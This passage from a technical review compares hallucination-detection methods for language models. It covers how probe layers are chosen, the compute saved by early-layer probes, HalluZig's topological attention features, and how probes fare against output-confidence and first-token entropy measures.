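The first effective peak has the best average in every column. The other rules are unreliable. The straightest path nearly matches the first peak on questions with Mistral but does much worse with Llama. A rule's failure doesn't refute the hypothesis behind it, because two rules based on the same hypothesis can perform differently. The last two rows share a hypothesis but differ by 0.046 on questions with Mistral.

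On questions, the advantage over validation loss is tiny, at 0.0003 for Llama and 0.007 for Mistral. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, validation loss did slightly better (0.711 against 0.706). On summaries, the advantage is larger, at 0.017 and 0.060. The main comparison omits two obvious alternatives, a fixed middle layer and the layer with the highest validation AUROC.

Choosing a layer without labels also has little benefit here, because training the probe requires labels anyway. Computing the intrinsic dimension of all 32 layers took about 10 seconds, while computing the validation losses took about 30, so the rule saves about 20 seconds. The choice of token mattered far more in this study. Reading the end of the first sentence instead of the last generated token raised Llama's average on questions from 0.725 to 0.875.

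### The cost of stopping at layer 4

All these rules are meant to find the best layer. A detector that must use little compute could instead use the earliest layer whose score is within a set tolerance of the best. In Lu and colleagues' sweep of Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning steps, a tolerance of 0.04 AUROC would allow layer 4 (0.843) instead of layer 16 (0.880), but a tolerance of 0.02 would not.

How much computation stopping early saves depends on whether the later layers still have to run. The layers of a 40-layer model all use about the same amount of computation, so running only the first four takes about a tenth of the layer computation.

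| Use of a layer-4 detector | Layers run per token, on average | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check of a finished text | 4 of 40 | 90% |
| Screening questions, none accepted | 4 of 40 | 90% |
| Screening questions, 80% accepted | 32.8 of 40 | 18% |
| Monitoring a model while it writes | 40 of 40 | None |

Stopping early saves the most computation when the check is separate, because the detector doesn't use the layers above the one it reads. Rathmayr and colleagues timed such a check on an A100 graphics card. One pass through the observer model took 60 milliseconds for the smallest observer and 198 for the largest, while the probe took less than half a millisecond. The largest observer has 48 layers, and its probe reads roughly the 29th. Removing the layers above that would cut the pass to about 120 milliseconds, if time is proportional to the number of layers, without changing the probe's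 score. Stopping at a tenth of the depth would take about 20 milliseconds, but nobody has measured how accurate these probes are there.

A detector that screens questions after layer 4 of a 40-layer model saves computation only when it rejects a question, because accepted questions still run through the other 36 layers. If it rejects 20% of questions, the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.8 layers per question. A layer-20 probe that rejected the same share would average 36, so the earlier probe saves only another 8% of the computation needed to read a question with all 40 layers. Both probes also avoid generating answers to the rejected questions, which may save more.

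When the model is generating text anyway, every layer has to run to produce each token, so the hidden states at layers 4 and 20 are both available without extra computation. In Llama-2-13B, a linear probe does 5,120 multiplications, compared with roughly 13 billion for the model to process one token.

Interrupting a bad answer saves computation, but the probe's depth hardly affects how much. Suppose a 40-layer model would generate a 200-token response, and the detector stops it at the 50th token. A layer-4 probe saves 16 more layer computations than a layer-20 probe, or 0.2% of the 8,000 in the full response.

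### Attention patterns in the first 70% of the layers

*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) reports a form of early detection that looks relevant here. Its detector turns each layer's attention into a graph, with tokens as points and the strongest 10% of attention weights as connections. It then uses zigzag persistence, a method for following shapes as connections appear and disappear, to find the layer where each closed loop forms and the layer where it breaks up. A random forest classifier learns from the pattern of these lifetimes.

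Samaga and colleagues computed the features up to different depths in Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Stopping at 70% of the depth gave over 98% of the final F1 score in both models. They interpret this as a sign that hallucination is encoded "relatively early".

The result suggests that the top 30% of layers add little to this detector. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found much the same when they added neurons from higher and higher layers. The result is not evidence for a signal at layer 4, because 70% depth in these 32-layer models is about layer 22, and the features there combine everything from the layers below. The detector also keeps only loops that last at least five layers, so a version limited to the first four layers would have no features.

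The 98% also measures F1 from zero, rather than from the score a detector would get by flagging every passage. The paper's accuracy figures imply a test set of 92 passages, and the detection rates in its best runs imply that 56 of them are hallucinated. Flagging every passage would then give an F1 of 0.76, while the best runs scored 0.80 for Llama and 0.82 for Vicuna. If the depth curves come from similar runs, a layer that reaches 98% of the final score achieves only about 65% to 75% of the final layer's improvement over flagging everything. With so few passages, one or two different decisions could account for the 2% difference.

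### Probes and output confidence

If a model is generating an answer anyway, its output probabilities require no extra computation, so a probe should be compared with them. *Detection Without Correction* made this comparison on its 500 trivia questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the model's answer, adjusted for length. The probe score is the best one over five token positions, from the last prompt token to the fourth answer token.

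| Model | Probe | Confidence | Probe minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Confidence scores higher in five of the seven models, although the paper's text reports six. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, while the table has 0.101. The larger figure may refer to the probe at the last prompt token, which scored 0.603 for Pythia-6.9B, 0.158 below confidence. Confidence scores higher than the probes at that position in all seven models.

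The paper argues that probes still have one unique advantage, because they can flag a question before the model has written anything. Its own confidence measure does need the complete answer. But Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, obtained a useful measure from the first meaningful answer token alone. They took the 100 most probable candidates for that token, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and computed

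confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. If two candidates have a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69 and confidence is 0.85. A single certain candidate gives 1, and 100 equally likely ones give 0.

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820 across two trivia datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Checking whether ten sampled answers agreed in meaning averaged 0.793 and took about eleven times as much generation. On TriviaQA, the dataset that *Detection Without Correction* also used, first-token confidence averaged 0.764.

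If the answer starts immediately, the probabilities for its first token are available once the model has read the prompt. First-token confidence can therefore also be used to screen questions, and it needs no labelled training data. It requires running the model through the last layer, so a layer-4 probe would still use less computation on rejected questions. Neither study compared such a probe with first-token confidence. Gabriel and Wang also warn that their measure will miss wrong answers given with high confidence.

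Other studies favour probes. Wang and colleagues' probes averaged 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral on questions, compared with 0.582 and 0.674 for an entropy measure based on ten sampled answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes on Qwen2.5-7B outperformed entropy and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the model. The studies probably disagree partly because Wang and colleagues trained on 9,000 examples per dataset, while *Detection Without Correction* had about 400 in each round of cross-validation.

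Probes have their clearest advantage on text the model did not write. On Lee and colleagues' supplied answers, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.533, compared with 0.952 for the best layer's probe. Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether a response contained anything unsupported and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. This method scored between 0.418 and 0.728, while the probes on the same observers scored at least 0.879. The comparison favours the trained probes, because the question was a single untuned prompt. Still, the separate check is where probes most outperform output probabilities and where an accurate early-layer probe would save the most computation.
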